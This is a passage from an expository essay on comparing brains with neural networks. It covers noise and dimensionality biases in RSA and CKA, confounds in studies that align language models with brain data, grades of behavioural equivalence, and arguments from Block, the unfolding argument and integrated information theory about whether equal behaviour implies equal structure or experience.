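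Small samples have a similar effect. If we toss two fair coins ten times each, the number of heads will differ about 82% of the time, so an observer who takes the observed frequencies as the true probabilities will usually find a divergence between the coins. Both problems arise when we compare brains with machines, because a researcher can read every unit of an artificial network exactly but has only a noisy and partial recording of the brain.

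Noise also distorts the distances that RSA uses. Even if two stimuli produce the same response, noise will make their recordings differ, and since a distance can't be negative, these errors don't average out to zero. If the squared distances for two pairs of stimuli are 1 and 9, and noise adds 10 to each on average, the recorded values will be about 11 and 19, so a ninefold difference shrinks to less than twofold. With enough noise, all stimuli appear equally far apart.

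*Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2016) uses a cross-validated distance to remove this bias. The researcher measures the difference between two responses in two separate runs and multiplies the results instead of squaring either one. If the true difference is zero and noise produces +2 in one run and −1 in the other, squaring gives 4 and 1, but multiplying gives −2. Over many measurements the products average to zero, because the noise in one run is unrelated to the noise in the other. The distances are right on average, but individual estimates can still be far from the truth, and the method needs repeated recordings.

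### Averaging within voxels

A functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scan records changes in blood oxygen, and each voxel reflects tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons. Whether this averaging matters depends on how the neurons are arranged. According to the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a large enough set of randomly weighted averages approximately preserves the distances between points. The number of averages needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of points and doesn't depend on the number of dimensions in the original space. If voxels sampled neurons at random, a modest number of voxels would therefore approximately reproduce the geometry of a huge population. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen suggest this may be why tables of distances from fMRI and from single cells sometimes look surprisingly similar.

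Neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex respond to the same part of the image but often prefer different orientations, so a voxel, which averages their activity, preserves location much better than orientation. Suppose four groups of neurons respond to a horizontal bar on the left, a vertical bar on the left, a horizontal bar on the right and a vertical bar on the right. Two horizontal bars produce (1, 0, 1, 0) and two vertical bars produce (0, 1, 0, 1), which are 2 units apart. Removing the right-hand horizontal bar gives (1, 0, 0, 0), which is only 1 unit from the original. If one voxel averages the two left-hand groups and another averages the two right-hand groups, the horizontal and vertical pairs both become (0.5, 0.5), and the single horizontal bar becomes (0.5, 0). The larger distance has fallen to zero, while the smaller one is still 0.5.

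Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen tested whether this could mislead researchers who use ordinary photographs by treating AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in images, as if it were a brain. They simulated fMRI data from each of its five convolutional layers for 12 imaginary subjects, using 92 images and 500 voxels per subject. Each voxel was a weighted average over a patch of the layer, with added noise. They then tried to identify which layer had produced the data.

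Standard RSA compared the simulated scans with the unaveraged layers and ranked the correct layer first in three of the five cases. For data from the third and fourth layers, another layer scored higher. More worryingly, a Bayesian version that also ignored the averaging gave the third layer a probability close to 1 when the data came from the second, fourth or fifth layer. It assumed that one of the unaveraged layers had produced the data, and because none had, it gave a high probability to the wrong one.

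They corrected for this by applying a measurement model, a simulation of how voxels sample activity, to each layer before comparing it with the data. They gave the analysis only a broad range of possible widths for the averaging, not the actual width, and it identified the correct layer in 58 of 60 individual datasets and in all five cases when they pooled the subjects. In effect, they restored the condition for the data processing inequality by putting both systems through the same kind of φ. This stops the averaging from looking like a difference between the brain and the model, though it doesn't recover the information that the averaging destroyed.

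The test favoured the method, because the correct layer was always among the candidates and the simulated voxels worked as the measurement model assumed. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen had not yet tried it on real scans. *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses* provides some support from real data, as a simple model of averaging substantially improved the predictions of several models in several brain regions. Averages with only positive weights exaggerate differences in overall activity relative to other differences. If two neurons both fire more for one face than for another, their average changes too, but if one fires more and the other fires less by the same amount, the average stays the same.

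When researchers don't know how voxels average, they can use a model that adapts to the data. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes models that contain tables of distances for several widths of averaging, and either select one table or combine them with non-negative weights. As with Williams's model M, the more freely the model can adapt, the less we can learn about the systems from a good fit.

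### Too few stimuli for too many units

Noise can make two systems look more alike under CKA, though it usually makes systems look less alike. CKA compares a table of products from each system. Each diagonal entry pairs a stimulus with itself, so it is a sum of squares and always positive. In random data, the other entries are sums of positive and negative products that largely cancel. When both systems have many more units than there are stimuli, the diagonal therefore dominates each table, and the tables look alike even if the systems have nothing in common.

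Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with random numbers. They compared a table of 1,024 samples and 1,024 features with others that had the same number of samples and between 10 and 250,000 features. The standard CKA score rose steadily with the number of features. They cite an approximation for the score of two unrelated random tables with N samples and P₁ and P₂ features, which we can write as

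√(P₁ / (P₁ + N + 1)) × √(P₂ / (P₂ + N + 1)).

This gives about 0.07 for the comparison with 10 features, 0.50 with 1,024 and 0.71 with 250,000. If both tables had 250,000 features, the result would be above 0.99.

The bias can also create false differences between brain regions. In the fMRI data that Murphy and colleagues used, the primary visual cortex had 997 voxels on average, and the left fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, had 112. With 720 images and a network layer of 100,000 units, random numbers in place of the brain data would give scores of about 0.76 for the visual cortex and 0.37 for the face area. A researcher could conclude that the network resembles the visual cortex twice as much as the face area, when the only difference is the number of voxels.

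Murphy and colleagues then compared real brain recordings with two image-recognition networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. They had fMRI recordings from three people for the 720 images, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure the magnetic fields of brain activity, from three people for 1,854 images. As a control, they shuffled the brain responses so that each was paired with the wrong image. Standard CKA hardly changed for fMRI and did not change at all for MEG, so most of the apparent match did not depend on how either system responded to particular images.

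A debiased version of CKA, which sets the diagonal to zero and adjusts the centring, gave scores near zero for random and shuffled data and small positive scores for correctly matched fMRI data. It also reproduced the familiar pattern of early visual regions best matching early network layers and later regions matching later layers. It found no match for MEG data, though Murphy and colleagues think better preprocessing or more data might change that. So the correction removes a false match but doesn't guarantee that the measure will detect a real one. Shuffling is a useful check for other measures too, because any remaining score can't come from the correspondence between stimuli.

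Parra (2026) reports in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* that correlations between language models and fMRI responses remain when researchers reduce the number of dimensions, and that they are specific to models trained on human language. Having more units than stimuli therefore does not fully explain these correlations, but they could still have causes other than a shared way of processing language.

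### Confounds behind a match

A score can be statistically sound and still reflect something trivial the two systems share. In an influential 2021 study, Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 language models could predict brain activity from people reading or listening to the same text. GPT2-XL, a model trained to predict the next word, did best, and in one dataset it accounted for all the variance that was not noise. They took this as evidence that the brain also works by prediction. Even untrained models did surprisingly well, which suggested that their architecture was itself somewhat brain-like.

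Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the three datasets, focusing on one in which people read short passages in an fMRI scanner. The original analysis had split sentences at random between training and test sets, so sentences from one passage often ended up in both. Brain activity changes slowly, and scans taken close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading. A model could therefore predict the test scans just by giving neighbouring sentences similar representations.

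To measure this effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a baseline with no information about language. It gave similar representations to nearby sentences in the same passage and unrelated ones to sentences in different passages. With the random split, this baseline predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. It also accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in another.

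The correction is to keep each passage whole, so that no passage is in both the training set and the test set. This reversed some results. With random splits, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL predicted brain activity best, but with whole passages, the middle layers did. The correlation between the two rankings of layers was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. *Open reviews* (2025), commenting on a later preprint by the same group, notes that random splits cause this problem for almost any data recorded over time.

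Keeping passages together doesn't remove confounds in the text itself. Feghhi and colleagues found that the number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage accounted for at least 98% of the variance that an untrained GPT2-XL explained. This happens because they represented each sentence by summing the model's activity over its words, and this activity has a positive average even before training, so longer sentences have larger totals. The model also adds a fixed pattern for each position in the text, which makes sentences in the same position resemble each other. For the trained model, length and position together with a fixed representation of each word's meaning accounted for 81% and 90% of the explained variance in the two experiments. In total, GPT2-XL explained only 3 to 4% of the variance in the scans, with no correction for noise.

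*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to 44 models. Once the researchers kept passages and stories together, models that predicted the next word better no longer reliably predicted the brain better. The correlation depended on including two simple models that ignore context. The results also depended on how the researchers extracted activity from the models. When they used only the activity at the last word or word fragment, as is common, models that read text in one direction significantly outperformed models that read in both directions in 51.1% of comparisons on the reading dataset. When they used averages or totals over all the words, this happened in fewer than 10%. The choice of φ therefore also matters for the machine, even though the observer has access to every unit.

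These results apply to three datasets. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other datasets and found random splits in only one of them. They also note that studies with longer and more natural stories often find that models that predict the next word better also predict brain activity better. Position may not always be a mere confound. In one of the three datasets, activity at many electrodes rises over a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning. A model that tracks word position will predict this rise, so controlling for position may remove part of a real similarity.

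*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found similarly mixed results in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Language models predicted activity across a wide network of brain regions in all three languages. But neither how surprising the words were nor how far the models compressed their information explained which layers predicted the brain best. The match seems real, though it may come mostly from stable relations between word meanings and tell us little about whether the brain and the models work the same way.

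Confounds can also affect comparisons of geometry. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows that two systems can have a high RSA score even though they classify objects in qualitatively different ways. If one system responds only to an object's size and another only to its redness, their tables of distances will match perfectly for a set of pictures in which redness increases in proportion to size. More pictures of the same kind would not help. Someone would have to suspect that size and redness are the relevant features, then change the pictures so that the two vary independently.

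Researchers have also proposed replacing the single score with more detailed measures. *Back to the Feature* examines which dimensions of a language model's activity contribute to its match with electrical recordings from people listening to a story. *Only Brains Align with Brains* tests whether a model reproduces the pattern of similarities between brain regions, as well as matching individual regions. A model is less likely to pass this test by accident, because a confound that raises the score for one region would also have to produce the right relations to the others. The test could still miss a confound that affects every region in line with the brain's own pattern.

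## What behavioural equivalence establishes and leaves open

Comparing two systems by their behaviour avoids many of the errors that come from recording their internal states, because inputs and outputs are usually much easier to record. Williams counts similar behaviour as one of two main kinds of evidence that systems are qualitatively alike. The strength of this evidence depends partly on what two systems must have in common if they behave the same way.

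### Grades of equivalence

In the weakest sense, two systems behave the same way if they have given the same outputs in every test so far. Behavioural equivalence requires the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, including sequences nobody will ever try. If the systems involve chance, it requires the same probability for each output.

Bisimulation, the yes-or-no relation behind the bisimulation metrics described earlier, also concerns the states that a system passes through. Two systems are bisimilar if we can match their states so that matched states have the same output and, whenever one system can step from a matched state to a new state, the other can step to a state that matches the new one. Behavioural equivalence guarantees bisimilarity for deterministic systems, in which the present state and the input fix the next state, but not for systems that involve chance.

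Suppose two prize machines each have a single button. On the first press a light flashes, and on the second the machine displays "win" or "lose" with equal probability. One machine draws the result at the first press and hides it, while the other draws it at the second press. Nobody could tell them apart by pressing the button. But after one press, the early-drawing machine is in a state that can lead to only one result, while the late-drawing machine is in a state that can still lead to either. They are behaviourally equivalent but not bisimilar, so bisimulation can distinguish systems whose internal differences never show in their outputs.

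### What a finite test can show

In practice we can run only finitely many tests. A lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare course gives the example of a machine with two buttons and a light. After an hour of experiments, button 0 has always turned the light off and button 1 has always turned it on. These results suggest a machine with two states, off and on, but they could also come from a machine with 41 states that responds in the same way until someone presses 1 forty times in a row, and then leaves the light on permanently.

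Edward Moore proved in 1956 that no finite series of tests can distinguish an unknown machine from every other machine it might be. However long the tests are, some machine with more states would give the same outputs during them and different outputs afterwards.

Tests of limited length can establish behavioural equivalence if we know the maximum number of states. Suppose two deterministic machines have at most m and n states, each state has a fixed output, and we can restart both machines between tests. If they give the same outputs throughout every sequence of m + n − 2 inputs, they are behaviourally equivalent. To prove this, we sort the states of both machines into groups by their outputs. We then split any group whose members can be told apart with one more input, and repeat. If every output is the same, the machines are already equivalent. Otherwise, we start with at least two groups.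 Each round adds at least one group until a round splits nothing, and after that no later round can split anything. There can be at most m + n groups, so m + n − 2 rounds are enough.

For machines with 2 and 41 states, this gives 41 inputs. The example requires all 41, because the shortest test that exposes the difference is forty presses of 1 followed by a press of 0. But there are about 2.2 trillion sequences of 41 presses, and trying them all at one per second would take about 70,000 years.

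A brain has far more states than this, since just a hundred neurons that are each on or off have about 10³⁰ joint states. The limit on the number of states is also a fact about a system's makeup, so even a perfect tester couldn't establish behavioural equivalence from behaviour alone. We can prove it if we know how both systems work, but that proof relies on more than tests.

### Exact and approximate copies

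Angius and Primiero, in *The Logic of Identity and Copy for Computational Artefacts*, use these relations to define different kinds of copy. They compare specifications, which describe the states that a program passes through and the steps between them:

- An exact copy has all the behaviours of the original and no others. Its specification is bisimilar to the original's.
- An inexact copy has all the behaviours of the original and may have more. It can match every step of the original, but the original may not be able to match every step of the copy.
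- An approximate copy shares some behaviours with the original, and each may have behaviours that the other lacks.

An exact copy can be built differently from the original. Angius and Primiero give the example of a specification for calculating factorials, which programmers can implement in Pascal or C and run on different machines. Bisimilar specifications can even have different numbers of states. For example, a loop that alternates between states A and B is bisimilar to a four-state loop that passes through A, B, a copy of A and a copy of B.

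Being an approximate copy is a much weaker relation. If we applied the definition beyond computer programs, a pocket calculator would count as an approximate copy of an accountant. The relation is also not transitive. One text editor might share only its spelling checker with a second, which shares only its printing function with a third, leaving the first and third with nothing in common. An argument from humans to apes to monkeys based on shared behaviour could fail in the same way, unless all three share the same behaviours.

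Angius and Primiero also warn that two artefacts that behaved the same way while being observed are not necessarily identical. Comparing a person with a machine by talking to both can therefore show at most that each is an approximate copy of the other.

### Merging states that have the same future

Suppose we could somehow establish full behavioural equivalence. Kanai and Ma describe exactly what the two systems would then share. They define the future behaviour of a state x in a deterministic system as

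b_x(w) = o(δ*(x, w)),

where w is any sequence of inputs, δ*(x, w) is the state that the system reaches from x after those inputs, and o gives the output of that state. Two states are equivalent if they have the same future behaviour for every w. Merging all the equivalent states that the system can reach produces its *canonical structure*.

For example, a machine might have one "off" state and two "on" states, and switch between the two "on" states whenever someone presses 1. If pressing 0 turns the light off from either "on" state, we couldn't tell the two apart by any sequence of presses. Merging them gives the ordinary two-state light.

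Any two systems that give the same outputs for every input history have the same canonical structure, apart from the names of the states. Behaviour therefore sets a minimum on the number of internal states. If a person would respond differently, now or later, after two histories, a behavioural equivalent of that person must be in a different state after each. The memory it needs to tell the histories apart could take almost any form.

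### A toy machine built in three ways

Kanai and Ma illustrate this with a small machine that has two binary variables, x and y. At each step it receives a binary input u and follows the rule

next x = y

next y = x XOR u.

XOR is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is the current value of x. If the machine starts with both variables at 0 and receives the inputs 1, 0 and 1, it goes through these states:

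| Step | x | y | Output | Next input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

The machine ends in the state where it started, so these three inputs do not affect its later behaviour. Its four possible states all have different futures, because the output shows x immediately and y one step later. The canonical structure therefore has four states.

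Kanai and Ma compare three ways to build the machine. The recurrent version has two registers, one for x and one for y, and overwrites both at each step. The unfolded version is a feedforward circuit, in which signals never return to a part they have already passed through. Each step has its own component for x and its own component for y, and the circuit computes each component's value only once. The lookup table stores the correct output for every input history and calculates nothing.

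All three give the outputs 0, 0, 1, 0 for the inputs 1, 0, 1, and they agree for any other inputs up to some maximum number of steps. A real circuit or table is finite, so it can't match the recurrent version beyond that maximum. An unlimited table could, but nobody could build one. To cover 100 inputs, the recurrent version needs 2 registers, the unfolded circuit needs 202 components and the table needs about 2.5 × 10³⁰ entries.

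The three versions behave differently if we change their internals. If we change x from 1 to 0 at step 2 in the recurrent version, the output changes immediately. It changes again at step 4, from 0 to 1, because the new value of x has passed through y and back to x. The same thing happens in the unfolded circuit if we change the component for x at step 2. Changing the lookup table's stored output for the history 1, 0 doesn't affect later outputs, because the entries for longer histories stay the same.

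A different intervention separates the recurrent version from the unfolded one. If we hold the y register at 0, the recurrent version outputs 0 at every step. The unfolded circuit has no component that lasts from step to step. If we fix its component for y at 0 at step 1, the first step at which y would have been 1, the output stays 0 through step 3. But the output is 1 at step 4, because y returns to 1 at step 3. To reproduce the effect of holding one register, we have to fix a series of components.

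| | Recurrent version | Unfolded circuit | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs for inputs 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Changing x at step 2 | Also changes the output at step 4 | Also changes the output at step 4 | Changes no later output |
| Holding y at 0 | Takes one lasting component | Takes a separate component for each step | Has no counterpart |

### Adding the mechanism to the structure

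Kanai and Ma build such tests into a *mechanism-enriched canonical structure*. Two states count as equivalent only if they would produce the same results for every input sequence, every admissible intervention and every admissible internal reading. If we allow only ordinary inputs and read only the final output, we get the canonical structure again. The enriched structures of the recurrent version and the unfolded circuit differ because we can't pair their interventions and readings one to one while preserving how they work.

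The result depends on which interventions are allowed. Someone could wire a single switch to every y component in the unfolded circuit and hold them all at once. Kanai and Ma could reply that the switch isn't part of the system's own organisation, since they require interventions and readings to follow divisions the system itself makes, as with the intrinsic partitions discussed earlier. But this reply shows only that the two versions are organised differently. Kanai and Ma leave open whether a lasting component matters to consciousness.

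They also describe a trace player, which stores the outputs from a single run and replays them. It gives 0, 0, 1, 0 whatever the inputs are, so it matches the recurrent version for the inputs 1, 0, 1 but not for 0, 0, 0, which should give only 0s. We could repair it by attaching a copy of the recurrent version that starts working as soon as the inputs differ from those in the stored run. The repaired player is behaviourally equivalent to the recurrent version, although the attached copy does nothing while the inputs are 1, 0, 1.

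The philosopher Tim Maudlin used a machine of this kind, called Olympia, in a 1989 argument against computational theories of consciousness. He asked how idle machinery could make a difference to what a system experiences now. Kanai and Ma answer that a component counts only if it helps to produce the system's current state. The y register does so at every step, while removing the copy attached to the trace player during this run would have no effect. This answer preserves the idea that counterfactuals matter, but it implies that two systems with the same responses to all possible inputs can differ in the structure they realise on a given run.

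### Block's lookup table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block used a much larger lookup table to argue that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It could converse as well as a person for as long as the stored conversations last. Block held that the machine has no intelligence of its own, because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

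If we accept his judgement about the machine, intelligence must depend partly on how a system produces its responses. Applying the argument to experience requires another premise, that looking up stored lines involves no experience, or at least none like ours. Most people would probably grant this, but it rests on intuition about a machine that nobody has seen.

Block's argument gives us little reason to suspect that any real system is a lookup table. If a person could choose from 1,000 remarks at each of 30 turns, the table would have to cover 10⁹⁰ histories, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So a system that fits inside a skull or a building and converses well for hours on subjects other people choose can't be a lookup table. It must calculate many of its responses, although perhaps not as a brain does.

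Some functionalists can deny that Block's machine is a mind. *From cacophony to hierarchy* distinguishes at least five varieties of functionalism, each of which ties consciousness to a different level of functional organisation. A theory based only on inputs and outputs would have to give the same verdict on the table and a person, but one that requires particular causal relations between internal states could exclude the table. Kanai and Ma similarly hold that a table could realise the same structure as a person only if its physical organisation also supported the same internal interventions and readings, in which case it would no longer be a mere table.

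### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues used the unfolded circuit in another argument, directed at theories that make consciousness depend on a system's causal structure, such as IIT. According to IIT, a conscious system must have integrated information, which means roughly that its causal powers don't reduce to those of separate parts. A strictly feedforward system has no integrated information, so it counts as unconscious under IIT.

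Doerig and colleagues start with a conscious system that contains feedback and unfold it into a feedforward system that gives the same outputs, including everything the original reports about its experiences. They argue that we can test theories of consciousness only against reports and other behaviour, which are the same for both systems. We could look inside and see that only one contains feedback, but counting feedback as evidence of experience would assume the theory we want to test. They conclude that theories on which consciousness requires feedback are either false, if the unfolded system is conscious, or untestable, if it isn't.

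The construction is sound, although it would be impractically large. If we treat a brain as a network that updates once a millisecond, unfolding an hour of its activity would take 3.6 million copies of every neuron. The dispute is over the claim that all the evidence comes from behaviour.

Defenders of IIT reject this claim. *Integrated information theory* starts from experience itself, and *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* objects that the argument ignores our first-person reasons for trusting reports from healthy adults. When I report seeing red, I know that I do see it, but nobody has comparable grounds for trusting the same words from an unfolded copy. This is a reasonable basis for developing a theory from human reports, but it doesn't let us check what the theory implies about the unfolded copy. Extending trust from my own reports to other people's also already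 assumes that similar makeup matters.

Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel later generalised the argument to any substitution that leaves a system's reports unchanged but alters what a theory implies about its experience. Many functionalist theories face the same difficulty as IIT because they also refer to internal organisation. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) argues that some of them survive. Its example is a Turing machine, an idealised computer, and a universal machine that carries out the same computation by following a description of the first. The universal machine goes through different states and may take longer, but its runs correspond to the original's for every input. A functionalist theory that depends only on this correspondence implies the same thing about the experience of both machines. Such a theory avoids the conflict by disregarding many differences in makeup, including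 some that Williams wants to count.

Kanai and Ma respond that unfolding preserves behaviour but not the mechanism-enriched structure. In their view, the unfolding argument works against theories based only on inputs and outputs, and against causal-structure theories that consider only what actually happens during a run. This seems to answer a slightly different question, because Doerig and colleagues can agree that interventions distinguish the two systems physically and still ask what evidence could show that the difference affects experience.

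If we accept their premises, the same difficulty applies to Williams's proposal. If two systems behave identically but have a large divergence in makeup, no behavioural test could show whether that divergence corresponds to any difference in experience. The argument doesn't show that there is no such difference, because a fact can exist even if nobody can test for it.

### Functionally equivalent systems in integrated information theory

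IIT allows systems with the same overall dynamics to have different cause-effect structures, and therefore different experiences. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa et al., 2022) illustrates this with three systems that count coins. If the theory is right, behavioural equivalence doesn't guarantee that two systems are alike in experience.

A smaller counter shows how this is possible. Suppose it has two binary parts, a and b, and returns to its starting state after every fourth coin, when a lamp comes on. Two designs go through these states, with a written first:

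| Coins | Ordinary counter | Alternative counter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 00 |
| 1 | 01 | 01 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 |
| 4 | 00 | 00 |

In the ordinary counter, b changes with every coin, and a changes only if b was 1. Part b therefore affects a, but a never affects b. In the alternative counter, a takes b's old value and b takes the opposite of a's old value, so each part affects the other. IIT requires influence in both directions for the two parts to form an integrated whole, so only the alternative counter qualifies.

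Transition matrices that treat each state as a bare label can't distinguish the two counters, so anyone who accepts IIT would need a representation that also records how each part affects the others. Bisimilarity, the strictest grade of equivalence, can't distinguish them either if we compare only what the lamp does.

According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), earlier work on IIT by Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch described a simple system with integrated information and a functionally equivalent system with more components and no integrated information. They also suggested that a digital computer would have very little integrated information, even if it simulated a brain down to its neurons and synapses, because what each transistor does depends directly on only a tiny part of the machine. That reason is not decisive by itself, since each neuron also connects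 directly to only a tiny fraction of the brain, and integrated information depends on how all the connections work together.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied integrated information theory (IIT) to a basic computer that stores its program in memory. They built both the computer and the systems it simulates from Boolean units, which are either 0 or 1. The computer was functionally equivalent to the system it simulated, but under IIT it was not phenomenally equivalent, meaning that any experience it had would differ from that system's. They found that this conclusion doesn't depend on what the simulated system does.

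In a stored-program computer, the program is data in memory, and the same circuits carry out its instructions whether the computer simulates a coin counter or a brain. Loading a different program changes the states of the circuits but doesn't rewire them to resemble the target. Findlay and colleagues conclude that, according to integrated information theory (IIT), a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, and possibly even the neurons in our brains, without having our experience.

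The conclusion is only as strong as IIT. A functionalist could accept the calculations and treat the result as a reason to reject IIT. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* argues that settling the disagreement will depend on how well each theory explains consciousness in humans, not on more sophisticated machines.

Kanai and Ma object to two assumptions in the analysis of the computer. One is that the computer's basic units must be pieces of hardware, when combinations of those pieces might describe its own organisation better. The other is IIT's exclusion postulate, which allows a system to be conscious only at the level of detail where its causal powers are most irreducible. They don't claim that exclusion is false, but without it, a simulation might have experience at the level of the simulated neurons, whatever IIT implies about the transistors.

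## Whether similar outputs imply similar internal representations

People designed the counters, circuits and lookup tables in the previous section to produce the same behaviour in different ways. Systems that learn their behaviour might vary less internally. If learning the same behaviour always led to the same internal organisation, comparing two systems' behaviour would also compare their structure, and Williams's two kinds of evidence would be the same kind. Artificial neural networks are well suited to testing this because researchers can read both their outputs and their internal representations exactly.

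### When the outputs match exactly

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study a family of models that includes language models such as GPT-2 and many image classifiers. A model in this family turns each input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), which is its final-layer internal representation. Each possible label y, such as a word or a class of image, also has a list of M numbers, g(y), which we can call its output vector. The model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products to get a score, f(x)·g(y). It then converts the scores into probabilities:

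p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all the labels.

The starting point is a theorem that several earlier groups had proved. Suppose two models have internal representations with the same number of dimensions, M, and give every label the same probability for every input. Suppose also that one of them meets a diversity condition, meaning that its internal representations and its output vectors both vary in all M dimensions. Then f(x) = A f′(x), where f(x) and f′(x) are the two models' internal representations of input x, and A is an invertible matrix that is the same for all inputs.

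The logarithm of the ratio between two labels' probabilities equals the dot product of f(x) and the difference between the labels' output vectors. Suppose M is 2, and in one model the differences between a reference label and two others are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the log ratios for some input are 2 and 1, then f(x) must be (2, 1). If the differences in another model are (2, 0) and (0, 1), the same log ratios require f′(x) to be (1, 1). When the two models give the same log ratios for every input, the first coordinate of f(x) is always double that of f′(x).

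This guarantee is limited, because an invertible linear map can change the geometry a great deal, as it did for the stretched system earlier. Even identical outputs therefore guarantee similar representations only under measures that are unaffected by any invertible linear map.

The diversity condition can also fail. A classifier with ten classes and 512-dimensional internal representations has only nine independent differences between output vectors, so the representations can vary in 503 directions without affecting any probability. The condition is easier to meet in a language model such as GPT-2, because it has about 50,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and far fewer dimensions.

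Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a similar result for exact equality. They also allow each label's score to include a fixed bonus, in which case the two internal representations may differ by a shift as well as a linear map.

These theorems cover only the last layer, and the networks may have different architectures before it. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) covers the weights of every layer in networks of ReLU units, which output 0 for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. It shows that most architectures have at least some weight settings that can be identified from the function the network computes. If a network has such weights, any other network of the same architecture that computes exactly the same function must have the same weights, apart from the order of the neurons, a positive rescaling of each, and exceptional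 choices of weights that the theorem excludes. Not every network has identifiable weights. For example, if a neuron affects nothing downstream, its incoming weights can change without changing the function.

### When the outputs almost match

Separately trained networks almost never match exactly, so the more practical question is what follows if their outputs are close. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small Kullback-Leibler divergence between the outputs guarantees nothing about the internal representations. Their proof constructs pairs of models in three steps:

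1. Start with a model whose output vectors all have the same length, and in which the inputs with a given label form a cluster near that label's output vector.
2. Make a second model by permuting the clusters. Each output vector moves with its cluster, so the most probable label for each input stays the same.
3. Lengthen the output vectors in both models, leaving the internal representations where they are.

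For example, suppose a model with two dimensions puts pictures of cats at (1, 0), dogs at (0, 1), cars at (−1, 0) and trucks at (0, −1). The output vectors point in the same four directions and each have length ρ. A second model swaps the dogs and the cars. For a picture of a cat, both models give "cat" a score of ρ. The first gives "dog" 0 and "car" −ρ, while the second gives "dog" −ρ and "car" 0.

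When ρ is 12, both models give "cat" a probability above 99.99%. The first gives "dog" a probability of about 6 in a million and "car" about 4 in 100 billion, and the second swaps these two probabilities. The models therefore differ by a factor of more than 100,000 on each of these labels, but this hardly affects the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which weights each label by its probability. The divergence is 0.19 bits when ρ is 3, 0.02 when it is 6 and 0.0001 when it is 12. At 12, someone who saw only labels drawn from one model's probabilities would need about 9,400 pictures, on average, to double the odds in favour of that model.

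The internal representations remain different however long the output vectors become. Cats are opposite cars in one model and opposite dogs in the other. Linear maps keep opposite points opposite, so no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other. The mean canonical correlation from CCA is 0.5 at every length.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated a more extreme pair of models, in which this correlation is close to zero:

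| Length of output vectors | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Mean canonical correlation | Log-likelihood variance distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 1.3176 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 | 1.3169 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 | 1.3171 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 | 1.3178 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 1.3175 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.3172 |

The same construction shows that when each training input has only one correct label, two models can both do almost perfectly on the training data and still have very different internal representations.

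Whether training produces such pairs is a separate question. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional final layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another, between the automobiles and the horses. The two models had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. The different arrangements look like the permutation in the proof. But the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the models was about 1.13, larger than any value in the table, so they performed equally well without giving nearly the same outputs. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten clusters, and most networks have many more dimensions.

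### Distances that do limit the difference

The last column of the table gives a distance between outputs that Nielsen and colleagues designed to avoid this failure. For each label, they take the logarithm of its probability in each model and rescale it by how much it varies. They then measure how much the difference between the two models varies from input to input. They do the same across labels, and the distance is essentially the largest of these values. Because the distance uses logarithms, a fall in probability from one in a million to one in a billion counts as much as a fall from one half to one in 2,000.

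If this distance is at most ε, the measure of dissimilarity between the internal representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The measure never exceeds 1, so the guarantee is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The two CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart, far too much for the guarantee to be informative.

Larger networks may become similar even without such a guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, to classify points in a plane. They trained each width twenty times and kept the networks with accuracy above 90%. The outputs of wider networks were closer under the new distance, and their internal representations were more similar and varied less from run to run. This suggests that large networks tend to reach similar solutions, though the task was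 very simple.

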